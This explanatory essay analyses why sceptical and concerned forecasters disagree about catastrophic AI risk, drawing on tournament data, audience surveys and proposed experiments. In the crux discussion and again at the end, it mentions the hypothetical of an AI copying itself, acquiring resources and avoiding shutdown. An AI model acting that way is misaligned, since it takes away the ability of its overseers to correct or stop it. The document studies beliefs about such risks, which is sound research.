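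One crux was whether, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought about it carefully expected to work. The median member of each group gave this a 5% chance. If it happened, the median concerned participant would lower their probability of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, which divides the odds by about 16. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate. Another crux was whether AI would copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it did, the median sceptic's odds of catastrophe would rise tenfold, while the concerned participants disagreed about whether they would become more or less worried.

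So the camps start from different numbers and also disagree about what counts as evidence. The median sceptic would respond strongly to a demonstration of dangerous abilities, and the median concerned participant to a theoretical result. Different starting assumptions can still explain the disagreement, because they can include views about how far to trust a long theoretical argument. Rosenberg and colleagues' observations best support this broader version of the explanation.

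Public debates show a similar pattern. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to map the arguments that AI's leading proponents and critics made on Lex Fridman's podcast. They disagreed mainly about causes and predictions, and only secondarily about morals. This fits the idea that the two sides have different models of how the world works. But someone who was merely loyal to a camp would probably also give causal arguments on a podcast, and the analysis covers only the reasons people gave, which may not be why they formed their opinions.

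Starting assumptions may come from personality. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics in the collaboration spent more time on each question and met more of their deadlines, and some early readers suspected that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. If temperament affects estimates of AI risk, people with similar temperaments could make the same errors without herding, even if they had never met or read the same books.

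### Did they look for confirming evidence?

Karger and colleagues favour this explanation. They argue that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence, but less so if people look for support for their existing views, and do so more freely when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. Their evidence is that the strongest believers in AI risk held extreme views only about the distant future and overestimated how worried other people were.

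Both findings fit the explanation, but other explanations would also predict them. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses humans should give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. That person may also overestimate how worried others are without seeking confirmation, because people who find an argument convincing tend to expect others to agree. The explanation should also apply equally to sceptics, because forecasters who say 0.0001% won't face embarrassment in 2100 either.

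The evidence on short-run forecasts is also mixed. The participants most and least concerned about AI gave similar forecasts on the tournament's shorter-run questions, as we would expect if this explanation were right. But when the researchers compared experts with superforecasters, the two groups disagreed on some questions that would soon be resolved. The experts gave clearly higher probabilities to the progress that AI went on to make. For example, the median expert expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2035.

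*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives the tournament's forecasts of human extinction from any cause by 2100, grouped by intersubjective accuracy, or how well forecasters predicted each other's forecasts.

| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fifth at predicting others | 0.4% | 1.1% | 2.8 |
| Worst fifth at predicting others | 7% | 32% | 4.6 |
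| Whole group (median) | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The two groups disagreed least among the people who best predicted what others would say. Perhaps these people understood the opposing arguments better, which would support the engagement explanation. But people with unusual views also tend to predict others badly, and removing them from both groups will by itself bring the groups closer. A fairer comparison would match people who have similar estimates of the risk but differ in how well they can explain the other side's case.

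### Were they loyal to their camps?

Each group in the collaboration expected to learn most from a change of mind among people like its own members. Learning whether superforecasters had become much more worried would give the median sceptic 1.15% of the highest possible value of information, and the median concerned participant 0.43%. Learning whether alignment researchers had become much less worried would give the median concerned participant 2.43% and the median sceptic nothing. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven wouldn't change their estimate.

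This could be loyalty, though Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely reflects a reasonable judgment about whose change of mind would be based on good evidence. Either way, if people take new evidence seriously only when their own camp does, their judgments are less independent. A mistake by a few trusted members could then spread through the whole camp, and nobody outside could correct it.

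Other results count against strong loyalty. Members of each camp disagreed about whether very rapid economic growth would be a bad sign, a question on which their camp had no settled interpretation to copy. Five of the concerned participants said that growth of more than 15% in a single year by 2070 would make a catastrophe more likely, and six said less likely. Among the sceptics, five said more likely, two said less likely and four expected no difference. The two camps' forecasts of whether such growth would happen did not overlap, with a range of 15% to 75% among the concerned and 0.1% to 11.2% among the sceptics.

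Loyalty to a camp may have made some people more stubborn, but it is a poor explanation for the whole gap between the two groups' forecasts. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts, which someone defending a camp would be reluctant to do. Most people also didn't treat the other group as an enemy. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied.

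### When standing firm is reasonable

A person can hold the same view through months of discussion without being biased, because hearing an argument they have already taken into account gives them no new evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues make this point about their own participants, who learned little about the future of AI from "mere discussions and reading comments online".

Surveys before and after the Harvard talk on AI risk fit this view. The event, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, began with a 13-minute talk by co-author Nate Soares, followed by a moderated conversation and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the moderator, Greg Kestin, divides the audience by how much they already knew about the arguments.

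| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The more people already knew, the less often they raised their estimates. The groups had started at similar levels, so the experts had room to raise theirs too. But there were only ten experts, and even if they were as likely to move up as the people who knew "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of them did. Familiarity also wasn't randomly assigned, and people who have spent years on a subject may keep their estimates because they know the arguments or because they are attached to their conclusions.

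Knowing the other side's arguments also doesn't justify ignoring its judgment. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that the concerned group's 20% is the right figure, and a 95% chance that 0.12% is. The sceptic's overall estimate should then be about 1.1%, roughly nine times the original 0.12%. To stay at 0.12%, a sceptic can give the 20% figure at most a 0.6% chance of being right, even if the alternative is no risk. A concerned participant can give the other side much more weight with a smaller proportional change, since even a 50% chance that the sceptics are right would only lower 20% to about 10%.

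A sceptic could object that averaging the two forecasts on a logarithmic scale instead, with a 5% weight on the concerned group's, gives only about 0.16%. The choice of method matters more than almost anything the two groups argued about. But someone who says 0.12% and also says the other side might well be right should explain how both can be true.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

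The best next experiment would separate the effect of arguments from the effect of numerical estimates. Organisers could collect private first estimates from a large panel and then randomly divide the panel into four groups.

| What the group sees | What a change in its forecasts would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | People are responding to the news or to second thoughts |
| Arguments without numbers | They had not fully considered the other side's case |
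| Numbers without arguments | They are herding, or treating the numbers as evidence |
| Both | Arguments and numbers may strengthen or weaken each other's effect |

If changes in people's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, a study would need about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 (a factor of about 1.6) between two groups. The tournament had fewer people than that, but LEAP's experts and superforecasters together would almost be enough. Editors would have to remove phrases like "almost certain" from the arguments, because readers could use them to infer roughly what number the writer has in mind.

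Among people who see only numbers, the organisers could also distinguish herding from the kind of inference that Ana and Ben made. They could show one group forecasts that took ten minutes and another group forecasts that took an hour, and tell both groups how long the forecasts took. People who treat the numbers as evidence should move more towards the forecasts that took an hour, while people who are herding would move by about the same amount in either group.

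A test for loyalty should change only the source of an argument. At the end of the collaboration, both groups wrote down the best arguments for each side, so the same argument often exists in two versions, one by a sceptic and one by a concerned participant. Organisers could choose closely matched pairs and tell a random half of the readers which camp each writer belonged to. If readers find their own side's version more convincing only when they know who wrote it, loyalty is affecting their judgment.

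To test whether people seek out evidence that confirms their views, organisers could offer everyone the same list of articles and record which ones they open. A random half would choose freely, and the rest would have to read an equal number from each side. If only the second group converged, people's choice of evidence would be keeping them apart. If neither group converged, different starting assumptions would become a more likely explanation for the disagreement. The institute also wants to know whether people who distrust long theoretical arguments about AI distrust them in other debates. Researchers could ask about subjects where the answer is already known to see whose distrust is better placed.

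The collaboration's participants have recorded how they would respond to 33 possible events, most of which will resolve by 2030. If evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe should rise from 0.1% to about 1%. Sceptics who make that change will have shown that they were waiting for a demonstration. If sceptics instead find reasons to stay at 0.1%, it will look much more likely that they were seeking confirming evidence or being loyal to their camp. The same test applies to concerned participants who said they would worry less if no such evidence appeared by the deadline.
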